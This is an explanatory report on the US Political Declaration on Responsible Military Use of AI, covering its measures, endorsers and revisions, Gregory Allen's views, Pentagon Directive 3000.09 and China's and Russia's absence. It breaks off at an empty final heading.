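# Gregory C. Allen on the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

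## What is the Declaration, who has endorsed it, and who is Gregory Allen?

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It is a non-binding statement of how armed forces should develop and use AI, and it covers both weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action and ordinary software such as payroll systems. The United States revised the text in November 2023, and about 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024. Gregory C. Allen is a former Pentagon official who went on to lead AI policy research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He has discussed the Declaration as an extension of the Pentagon's rules and has asked what it means that China and Russia have not endorsed it.

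### Two documents from one summit

Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the Declaration at the end of a two-day summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first in a series. She said the text "can be a focal point for international cooperation", according to an Associated Press report in TribLive.

The summit also produced its own document that day, which is easy to confuse with the Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands, which organised the summit with South Korea as co-host, announced a joint "call to action" to make the responsible use of military AI a higher political priority. Representatives of 57 governments agreed to it, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a report in the *American Journal of International Law*. They included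 every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. The signatories promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to write national strategies and principles.

China was one of the signatories of the Call to Action in The Hague, but it has not endorsed the American text, as Carnegie Council (2024) pointed out. Jenkins said that the United States would engage "with any country that is interested in joining us", according to a Reuters story that the Lincoln Daily News carried as *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). No country publicly joined for some months, and at the end of October 2023 the State Department had still not announced any endorsers.

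### The ten measures

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosts the full text of the November 2023 version, which fills two pages with ten measures lettered A to J, six closing pledges and a short paragraph of definitions. The closest reading of it is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary that goes through the measures one at a time. Shawn Steene advised the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy and helped to develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks advised the US Army's senior lawyer on the law of war and did not help to develop it. They wrote the commentary to promote the Declaration, so it is good evidence of what American officials meant by the text but weaker evidence of how other governments read it.

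Under Measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and apply the principles. Under Measure B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that their forces use AI in keeping with their existing legal obligations, especially under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians. They should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, which Steene and Jenks take to mean going beyond what the law requires.

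Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Steene and Jenks note that this measure covers development and deployment but not use, which other measures address. They cite as an example the review by top officials under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

Under measure D, states take "proactive steps" against unintended bias. The word "unintended" matters because a military may build some preferences into a system on purpose. Steene and Jenks imagine software that helps screen officers for promotion and deliberately favours air defence specialists or people with language skills.

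Measure E calls for appropriate care from those who develop, deploy or use military AI. Under Measure G, those who use it or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. Under Measure F, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit, but only by a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the measure gives outsiders no right to inspect this material.

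The remaining measures are about engineering. A system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" (H) and be rigorously tested within those uses for as long as it is in service (I). If it keeps learning after deployment, its owners should check that its safety features have not degraded. It should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways (J).

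All ten of the Declaration's measures apply to "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks interpret broadly to include decision support for commanders, analysis of surveillance data, recruitment and accounting. The breadth was deliberate. In *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023), written answers to a defence news site, the U.S. State Department described the military use of AI as a broader issue than AI in weapons, and the Declaration as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines" for that wider field.

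The Declaration is "non-legally binding." According to Steene and Jenks, it neither changes an endorsing state's existing obligations under international law nor adds new ones. If a government endorses the Declaration and then fields a barely tested targeting system, it has gone back on a public promise but has not broken international law on that ground alone. If the system then causes an unlawful attack on civilians, the state is responsible under humanitarian law, just as it would be if it had not endorsed the Declaration.

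The Declaration provides for no inspections, reporting deadlines or penalties. In its closing pledges, the endorsing states do undertake to implement the measures, keep discussing them with each other, promote them elsewhere, and "release appropriate information" about implementation, though each state decides what information is appropriate.

### From twelve practices to ten

The February draft had twelve practices, all of which appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The ten measures of November leave out two of them.

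The new version's closing pledges still include a promise to go on discussing how to put the practices into effect, although Michael Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, wrote that the new version abandoned it. The new version did drop a sentence asking states to consider how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI.

The other was the clause on nuclear weapons, which was removed entirely. It would have had states keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's report on the launch, *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, opened with it. Depp, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, explains that many of the states whose support Washington wanted were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because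 they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give the same explanation but cite Depp for it, so their account is not independent confirmation.

How much the removal weakened the Declaration is debatable. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint statement with Britain and France. Those three were the only nuclear-armed states that had endorsed the Declaration when Depp wrote in March 2024, so the clause would have added little to their existing promises. It would have mattered more for Israel, which endorsed the Declaration later that year and which Depp listed as having made no such promise.

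Depp regards the other changes as improvements or as trivial. Several are improvements, such as the new warning about automation bias and the new requirement that design methods be transparent as well as auditable. But some edits loosened the text. The February draft called for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase in line with the Pentagon's weapons policy. Human Rights Watch had challenged the United States to define "appropriate", but the November version dropped the standard instead. The draft also called for states to publish their principles for military AI, while measure A has them only adopt and implement the Declaration's. The draft called for states to build systems that they could disengage or deactivate, but measure J gives this only as an example of a suitable safeguard. Each of these changes gives endorsing governments more discretion, which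 probably made the Declaration easier to endorse.

### The endorsing states

Counts of the endorsers often differ by one because some include the United States and others include only the countries that joined it. Steene and Jenks report that Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Fox Business, in *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*, reports her figure as 31, and Depp also writes of 31 original signatories, so the 32 almost certainly include the United States. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department marked the start of implementation with a statement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), that named 45 countries besides the United States, 46 in all. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, an article for the Pentagon's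 news service, put the total at 47 on 22 November but did not specify whether it included the United States.

The clearest figure for endorsements is from 9 January 2024, when Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office handled policy on AI and autonomy, said there were 51, including the United States. He said this in a public conversation with Allen, transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024).

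In March the law firm Akin Gump counted 54 endorsing states in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), again without saying whether the total included the United States. Two months later, in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), the department's representative spoke of "we and now 54 partners", which makes 55 with the United States. Either another state had joined in the meantime or the firm and the department were counting differently.

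The figure of 58 comes from *Rules of Engagement*, a University of Pennsylvania profile of Horowitz, which cites the State Department's website as of 27 November 2024. Palayer and Bruun give the same number for the end of December. Neither source makes clear whether the 58 include the United States. No later count was found, nor any announcement of a state joining or withdrawing in 2025 or 2026. The United States and China did not join a separate declaration at the 2026 REAIM summit, according to the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

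More than half of the early endorsers were European, and the November 2023 list includes most of the expected US allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. It also includes Libya, Malawi, Liberia, Morocco and Singapore. Horowitz was proud of this range and told Allen that the group was "not just the usual suspects". Depp noted in March 2024 that Norway, a NATO ally, had not yet endorsed, and he named the Philippines as another priority for American diplomacy.

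Ukraine and Israel, both at war, endorsed the Declaration during 2024. Both are missing from the November 2023 list but appear on the list from a year later. Israel must have joined late in the year, since a speaker on the Just Security podcast still described it as outside the Declaration in September 2024. The speaker also noted that Israel was using AI tools on the battlefield in Gaza. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had not endorsed the Declaration by late November 2024. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had not endorsed it when Depp wrote in spring 2024.

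### Gregory Allen

Allen left government before the Declaration existed. At the Pentagon, he was director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was then responsible for speeding up the military's adoption of AI. CSIS (2022) announced his arrival there that April and credited him with overseeing the department's AI strategy, developing mechanisms for AI governance and ethics, and leading frequent diplomatic meetings with foreign governments and militaries, including China's. Before joining the Pentagon, he worked on market analysis and competitive strategy at the space company Blue Origin.

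A year after Allen joined CSIS, the think tank opened the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies with a $5 million commitment from the technology entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani, and CSIS (2023) named Allen its founding director. He held that post when he spoke with Horowitz. He announced his departure from CSIS on 16 April 2026 in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, an episode of the show he had founded there. By September he was appearing as founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. His speaker's biography for a trade event, SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, features two CSIS reports on export controls, from 2022 and 2024, most prominently. He is better known for his work on semiconductors and China than for his work on diplomatic texts about military AI.

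Allen has made few public remarks about the Declaration. He has published no known article about it and made no known comment during the week of its launch. The Washington Times (2023) mentioned him in its launch-day report, but only to cite his 2017 study of AI and national security.

That leaves the January 2024 conversation as the main source, an interview in which Allen asks the questions. Only a few minutes of it concern the Declaration. Allen introduces the text as expressing the thinking behind Directive 3000.09 in foreign policy. He asks what countries commit to when they sign and what follows from the absence of Russia and China, then what it would suggest if Russia or Ukraine began to use the kind of weapons the text covers. His questions are much better evidence of what he thought important than of what he believed.

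Horowitz was defending his own government's policy, and perhaps his own draft. The University of Pennsylvania, his employer outside government, credits him with writing the Declaration, although Steene and Jenks attribute it to a number of officials in two departments, together with allies and partners. The closest Allen came to a verdict in front of Horowitz was saying that the Declaration had "gotten some real diplomatic momentum", though a host might say that to a guest out of politeness.

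## How does Allen connect the Declaration to the Pentagon's own rules?

In a conversation with Horowitz in January 2024, Allen said that the "ideas and logic underpinning" Directive 3000.09 "are now also reflected in U.S. foreign policy" through the Declaration. Horowitz agreed but, according to CSIS's transcript, drew the connection more widely, describing a "through line" of responsible behaviour that includes the directive, the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, and Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. When Allen asked what countries sign up to, Horowitz mentioned humanitarian law, testing and other mechanisms of good governance that Pentagon policy sets out in much more detail.

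Allen thus traced the Declaration to a policy on weapons, while Horowitz traced it to a set of related policies. Which account fits better depends on what the directive requires, which people inside the Pentagon have often misunderstood.

### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the United States launched the Declaration. Allen's fullest account of the directive is a June 2022 CSIS commentary on the older version, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He writes that the directive does not ban any autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. A missile that steers itself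 towards a tank chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous, and using AI to improve a hypersonic weapon's flight path does not make the weapon autonomous. The definition does not depend on machine learning, because conventional software can let some weapons find and attack targets on their own.

Anyone at the Pentagon who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must either show that it falls under an exemption or take it through senior review. Under the 2012 version of the directive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that the weapon met 11 requirements beyond the usual legal and safety rules. Allen told Horowitz that the name undersold an "astonishingly senior review process", since most of the department's "heavy hitters" had to approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. He said the directive does not ban these weapons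 but subjects them to additional scrutiny, both technical and by the department's leaders. Horowitz accepted this "more or less", adding that every American weapon, autonomous or not, must be able to comply with humanitarian law.

Allen's evidence that the military misread its own policy comes from two officers. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's office for defence against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. Allen responds, "He is simply wrong." The directive expressly exempted from senior review the kind of defensive system that Pelini worked on. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human must take part in any decision to use lethal force against a person. Murray is a weaker example, because he was describing his own limit and said only that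 he thought it was well within current policy.

Others noticed the same confusion. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, and Human Rights Watch had called the original directive a moratorium. Horowitz told Allen that outsiders suspected the Pentagon of "building killer robots in the basement" while some insiders believed the policy prohibited such weapons.

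This confusion weakens Allen's suggestion that the strongest proof of the review's rigour may be that no Pentagon organisation had tried to pass it. People who wrongly believe that a policy forbids their project will not apply either. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* cites a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The article says that either no programme had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for any that did. In January 2023 Pentagon officials declined to comment on individual weapons. Since no weapon is known to have gone through the review, there is little evidence of how well it works.

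### What Allen asked for and what the Pentagon changed

Allen wanted the Pentagon to clarify four things: how a weapon's use of AI affects the requirements, whether retraining a machine-learning model requires a new review, which features make a weapon autonomous, and which weapons need senior review. The January 2023 revision addressed each to some degree. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, annotates the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

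The Pentagon responded most directly to Allen's request about retraining. Developers have to retrain machine-learning models as battlefield conditions change, and Allen warned that repeating the review each time could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. He proposed that the reviewers approve the process for retraining and testing, and state in advance which new features would trigger another review. Under the revised directive, a modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the reviewers approved. This is close to his proposal, although officials must judge what counts as substantial.

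Allen had suggested a diagram in a separate handbook to show which weapons need review. The Pentagon printed a flowchart in the directive itself and set up a working group to advise weapons developers. It also widened the exemptions. A supervised system that defends a base against a mass missile attack no longer has to be at the base to qualify, and a supervised system that defends an uncrewed vehicle needs no senior review as long as it targets equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that under this wording an armed robot dog could wander near enemy tanks, which the article notes tend to have people inside, and fight them in self-defence.

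The revision kept the core definition of an autonomous weapon but explained what it means for an operator to select a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document. It still leaves hard cases, such as one described in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks.

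Allen's question about AI got the least complete answer. The revision adds requirements for weapons that incorporate AI, but whether a weapon needs senior review still depends on its autonomy. The glossary that Scharre annotates has no entry for "AI-enabled", the term Allen wanted the Pentagon to define.

None of this shows that Allen influenced the revision. Horowitz told Allen that he had written "persuasively" about the directive, but the Pentagon had announced the revision before Allen published his list.

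### What passed into the Declaration

Much of the Declaration's language comes from the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, which are that its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department promised to minimise unintended bias, to keep data sources and design procedures auditable, to give each system "explicit, well-defined uses", to test it throughout its life, and to be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Measures D, F, H, I and J of the Declaration follow these promises closely, in places word for word. The 2012 directive predates the principles and incorporated them only in January 2023.

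Allen's sentence is accurate about the revised directive, but Horowitz's broader account explains more of the Declaration. The Declaration follows the directive's original logic mainly in measure C, on oversight by senior officials.

| | Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | The Declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, except cyber weapons and mines | All military AI, including office software |
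| Senior oversight | Two named under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approve a weapon before development; the vice chairman and two under secretaries approve it again before fielding | Senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications"; each state decides who and how |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Appropriate care and adequate training |
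| Testing | Realistic tests against an adversary's likely countermeasures, with further tests after changes | Rigorous tests within the system's defined uses, throughout its life |
| Switching off | Clear procedures for operators to deactivate functions | An example of a suitable safeguard |
| Limits on an attack | A time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions | No specific limit |
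| Exceptions | Four exempt categories, and a waiver for urgent military need | None |

The Declaration's wider scope matters in practice because the directive covers only weapons. A program that recommends targets to a commander can fall outside the directive, even if the commander follows every recommendation. In March 2026 ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* summarised Horowitz's view of the real risks as "less about killer drones and more about generals over-trusting their dashboards". The Declaration covers such software and warns against automation bias.

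This breadth makes the Declaration less precise. The directive has force inside the Pentagon because named officials can refuse to sign, and because a definition determines which weapons they must review. The Declaration names no such officials and contains no such definition. A government could satisfy measure C by giving one deputy minister a list of AI projects to look over once a year.

### The Harpy under both documents

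Allen illustrates how the two documents differ in practice with the Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries. He chose it because it is decades old and its maker openly calls it an autonomous weapon. In autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals that match its onboard library. When it detects a match, usually from an air defence radar, it flies into the source and attacks it without a human approving the target.

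If the US Army proposed to develop a drone of this kind under the 2023 directive, the drone would need senior review. It counts as autonomous because the operator chooses the area and the types of radar but not the particular radar, and a type of target is not a "specific target group". The defensive exemptions do not apply because the drone hunts for targets and does not defend a base, ship or vehicle under attack.

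Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to verify seven points. The limits on time and area should be easy to meet, since the drone has limited endurance and a limited search area. It would be harder to address the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The Army would need to explain what happens if a civilian radar gives off a similar signal, or if the enemy puts a military radar beside a hospital. Before fielding, there would be a second review, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers would want test results, trained operators and a completed legal review. If the Army later added very different radars to the library, it might have to start the process again.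 The deputy secretary of defense could waive the whole process if the need was urgent.

An endorsing state that developed the same drone would have fewer requirements to meet. The Declaration's scope is broad enough that it probably covers the Harpy, even though the drone needs no machine learning. The government should take appropriate steps such as a legal review, have senior officials oversee the project, define the drone's uses, test it, train its operators and build in safeguards. It would not have to limit how long the drone may search, set out a formal approval process or tell anyone what it decided. Israel, as an endorsing state, can keep making the Harpy without breaking any of the ten measures.

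### Scrutiny or a ban

Critics of the directive object to that outcome. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a review of the 2023 text two days before the Declaration's launch. They criticize the directive for prohibiting no autonomous weapons, not even those that target people, and for letting officials waive the review it requires. It does not explain which levels of human judgment are "appropriate" or who decides. The 2012 version sought to "ensure" that systems were robust enough, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence". The new version also permits exports through existing procedures and so does nothing to curb proliferation. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint", and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought its clearer procedure was meant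 to give project managers "a green light".

None of these critics was discussing the Declaration, but their argument extends to it. If the directive is mainly guidance on how the Pentagon should build autonomous weapons properly, a diplomatic text with the same logic implies that dozens of other governments may build them too. One reply is that those governments were already free to do so. The Declaration's effect is more indirect, in that it gives states a respectable alternative to the treaty that Human Rights Watch says more than 70 countries want.

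Allen's CSIS commentary gives reasons to prefer scrutiny to a ban, though he has not explicitly argued against one. Dozens of militaries already use some autonomous weapons, such as missile defences, and other states broadly accept them. New technology or a new threat might make other types desirable, and he mentions the possibility that Russia would use AI-enabled autonomous weapons in Ukraine. A demanding review keeps that option open while setting a high standard. In 2024 he added that autonomous weapons, like all weapons, can be used in evil ways, but that militaries can also use them in full accordance with the laws of war.

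The point about missile defences does not answer Human Rights Watch's proposed ban, which would cover weapons that lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be regulated. Human Rights Watch also concedes that it may be legitimate to exempt defences against incoming attacks from senior review. Allen's real disagreement with Human Rights Watch is over whether a government should give up offensive weapons that an adversary may field. His case on that question depends on the review being as strict as he describes. The Declaration adopts the directive's refusal to ban weapons but lets each state decide how strict its own review will be, so his case is harder to apply to it.

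### Pentagon policy in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the department retaliated in February and March. The dispute was partly about whether the government or its suppliers should set limits on military AI beyond those in law.

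Allen covered the dispute in two episodes of *The AI Policy Podcast* with his colleague Matt Mande. According to their descriptions, the 25 February episode, CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon and What It Means for Military AI*, covers the best arguments for either side and what might follow if the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The 11 March episode, CSIS's *Anthropic Goes to Court While Claude Goes to War in Iran* (2026), covers that designation, Anthropic's lawsuits and the use of its model Claude in the war in Iran. The descriptions don't give Allen's opinions or mention the directive or the Declaration, so they are no evidence that he had changed his mind about either document.

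On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and is meant to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it calls for rigorous testing, reliable and controllable AI, and commanders who remain accountable. An update consistent with the memorandum could shorten the senior review or leave it largely unchanged.

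A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to warn that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also feared that an adversary might trigger such incidents in hastily fielded weapons to make allies stop letting American forces use their bases. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December, no report had emerged that Hegseth had either issued the update or missed the deadline, so the January 2023 version is the latest known text. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued work on the weapons themselves. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to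 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The June memorandum does not mention the Declaration. Its main diplomatic instruction is for the secretary of state to work with allies against threats from foreign AI. The Declaration does not depend on the directive, so changing the directive would not change the Declaration's wording. But American officials have used the directive to explain what responsible oversight looks like in practice, and a weaker senior review would make that example less persuasive to other governments.

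## What does Allen make of the absence of China and Russia?

When Allen spoke with Horowitz in January 2024, he remarked that the list of endorsing states "did not include, notably, Russia and China". He asked what their absence implied and what the United States hoped for. According to CSIS's transcript, Horowitz answered only the second question. He said the norms amount to good governance and serve every state, because nobody wants a military system that behaves unpredictably or makes miscalculation more likely. He hoped that more countries would join, and "that includes everyone".

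Allen neither pressed him nor offered his own answer. But he had already answered much of the question in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a CSIS commentary from May 2022 that draws on his time at the Pentagon. He wrote it nine months before the Declaration existed, and almost all of it is about China.

### The PLA's two refusals

Allen starts with the danger of accidents. The US military has decades of experience in preventing failures in conventional software, but machine learning fails in new ways, and the Pentagon had responded with ethical principles, updated safety standards and research on reliability. Allen argues that even if this work eliminated every AI accident in American systems, failures in Chinese and Russian systems would still endanger the United States. In his hypothetical example, a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reports an American surprise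 attack, and China starts a war in the belief that it is retaliating.

One remedy is for the US and Chinese militaries to talk. A US national commission on AI recommended such talks in March 2021, and prominent Chinese figures seemed to agree. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the two sides would need more rules on AI. Fu Ying, a senior figure in China's legislature, published similar calls.

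While Allen worked at the Pentagon, it twice asked the PLA to discuss military AI, and both times the PLA refused to put the subject on the agenda. Allen wrote that these facts were unclassified but that the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

He was in a position to know, but the claim rests on his word. He gives no dates and does not report what reason the PLA gave, if any. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, later described similar trouble in discussing nuclear policy with China. In Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), she recalled that Chinese officials could not answer many American questions at a meeting in November 2023. China had also not taken up a modest American proposal that each side notify the other of missile launches. Stewart attributed part of the difficulty to a disagreement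 over basic concepts, including whether transparency is stabilising, as Washington believes.

Allen attributes the refusals to China's incentives. The United States already publishes a great deal about how it reduces AI risk, so China can learn from it without giving anything in return. China also earns praise for calling for dialogue, without taking on the burdens of participating. Allen gives the example of the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who in a book cited China's public diplomacy as an encouraging sign. Allen writes that the United States, meanwhile, knows very little about how the PLA tests its AI or who is responsible for preventing accidents.

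The structure of the Chinese state makes its public statements harder to interpret. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the government that runs the foreign ministry. Xi Jinping leads both the party and the government, but the ministry cannot speak for the PLA with the authority that the State Department has to speak for the US military. Allen concludes that statements by Chinese diplomats at the United Nations are no substitute for direct talks between the Pentagon and the PLA.

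He finds a similar gap between words and actions in China's position on autonomous weapons. In papers submitted to UN discussions in 2016 and 2018, China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them. Allen asks why, in that case, Chinese companies build and export AI-enabled weapons that they advertise as lethal and autonomous. The Chinese military owns some of these companies. A ban on use alone would allow a state to build the weapons, but the exports are harder to explain, because foreign buyers presumably want weapons they can use.

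China has described the danger of military AI in terms close to Allen's. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 official Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. The PLA's silence may therefore reflect Beijing's doubt that talking to the Pentagon would reduce the risk, rather than indifference to it.

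### What this implies for a voluntary declaration

Allen has not publicly applied this argument to the Declaration, so its implications here are inferred. An endorsement by China's foreign ministry would be weak evidence of what the PLA does, because the ministry could not vouch for the PLA, no outsider would have the right to check, and China would gain the reputational benefit immediately. China's absence leaves the risk that most concerned Allen unchanged, because careful testing by 58 other states does not make a Chinese early-warning system more reliable.

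These two points are in tension, because if a Chinese endorsement would prove little, the United States loses little by not having one. Allen's argument is really a case for a conversation between the people who run the systems, which the Declaration could encourage but cannot provide.

Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reported a simpler explanation for China's absence in November 2023. Analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. That fits China's decision to sign the Call to Action in The Hague, which mostly promised more dialogue. But the Declaration does little to limit anyone's options, so its being an American initiative may have mattered as much as its content.

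The main reply to Allen's pessimism is that norms can matter even when the most important states don't adopt them. Stewart argued in her interview that governments should first agree on what counts as irresponsible and could later turn that into binding rules. She said that they did not yet have a standard definition of AI, and that a treaty can't be enforced if its parties disagree about its terms. As an example of this approach, she cited the American campaign against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Some 155 countries had backed a UN resolution against such tests, and 37 had gone further with national statements or domestic legislation.

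Anti-satellite tests, however, are unusually easy to detect because, as Stewart pointed out, the missile rises from the ground and leaves debris in orbit. Other states have no comparable way to see whether an army tested its targeting software properly or trained its officers to question it. They can punish misconduct only after something exposes it, such as a leak or a fatal accident. The reply is more convincing about later agreements, because definitions and testing methods that the endorsing states work out now would be ready if China decided to negotiate.

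Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed using the Declaration in this way in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in May 2026. They suggested that the two presidents update its principles and have their militaries work out the details. They acknowledged China's poor record of keeping earlier promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but thought that Washington would benefit even if the effort failed. If China walked out or grandstanded, it would look "recalcitrant" and the United States would look responsible.

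Allen had ended his commentary by writing that the world should at least know that China was the one refusing to talk. Anyone can see that China is not on the Declaration's list of endorsing states, so the Declaration does this better than the Pentagon's private requests for talks, which stayed unknown until Allen revealed them.

### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Allen's evidence about the PLA does not explain Russia's absence. Russia was unlikely to endorse an American text on military AI because relations between Washington and Moscow had collapsed over Ukraine. Stewart said that Russia had rejected an American proposal for nuclear arms control talks in late 2023 specifically because of US support for Kyiv.

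Allen asked Horowitz what it would suggest if either side in the war in Ukraine began to use autonomous weapons. He said that Russia had systems advertised as capable of autonomous attack, and that a Ukrainian minister had called the use of autonomous weapons logical and inevitable. Earlier in the conversation, Allen had described the military pressure to use them. When an enemy jams the link to a remotely piloted weapon, the weapon is useless unless it can operate autonomously.

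Horowitz was reluctant to speculate and warned that much of the talk about such systems was hype. He said that if Russia did use an autonomous weapon, the United States would probably be concerned about how Russia was fighting the war and whether it was complying with humanitarian law, rather than about the weapon's autonomy. Allen agreed, saying that a military that was "intentionally bombing hospitals with remotely piloted weapons" would presumably do the same with autonomous ones.

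His remark points to a limit the Declaration would have no matter who endorsed it. Most of its measures are meant to prevent accidents, bias and careless use. Better testing and training would do little to protect civilians from a government that attacks them on purpose, and might make that government's weapons more effective.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Allen also asked about AI in nuclear command and control, which some members of Congress wanted to ban by law. Horowitz pointed to the commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which made explicit what commanders had previously implied. He invited every nuclear-armed state to match it. The United States had by then removed the corresponding clause from the Declaration, though neither man mentioned the removal.

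Allen then asked whether China or Russia had given any signal, even implied, of a similar policy. Horowitz said he could not comment. When Allen asked whether talks with China on military AI risks were desirable and likely, Horowitz said the Pentagon would welcome them but did not say how likely they were. He noted that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to resume contacts between their militaries and to hold talks on AI safety. Allen did not mention the PLA's two refusals.

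The US and Chinese governments held their talks on AI in May 2024. Allen's CSIS podcast covered them in the episode *AI Seoul Summit, U.S.-China AI Safety Readout, and the Zhousidun Dataset*, but the episode's description does not give his assessment. That November, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American summary that Lonergan quotes. According to CNAS, the agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy".

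The agreement publicly answered Allen's question about China. Because Xi commands both the foreign ministry and the PLA, it also avoided the problem that the ministry cannot speak for the PLA. But it would not prevent the accident that Allen imagined in 2022, in which human leaders remain in control and order a strike because a machine has given them false information. To reduce that risk, the two militaries would have to discuss how they test their warning systems and how much their officers rely on them. In May 2026, Stokes and Remler were still calling for expert talks on AI in nuclear operations.

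### The talks of 2026

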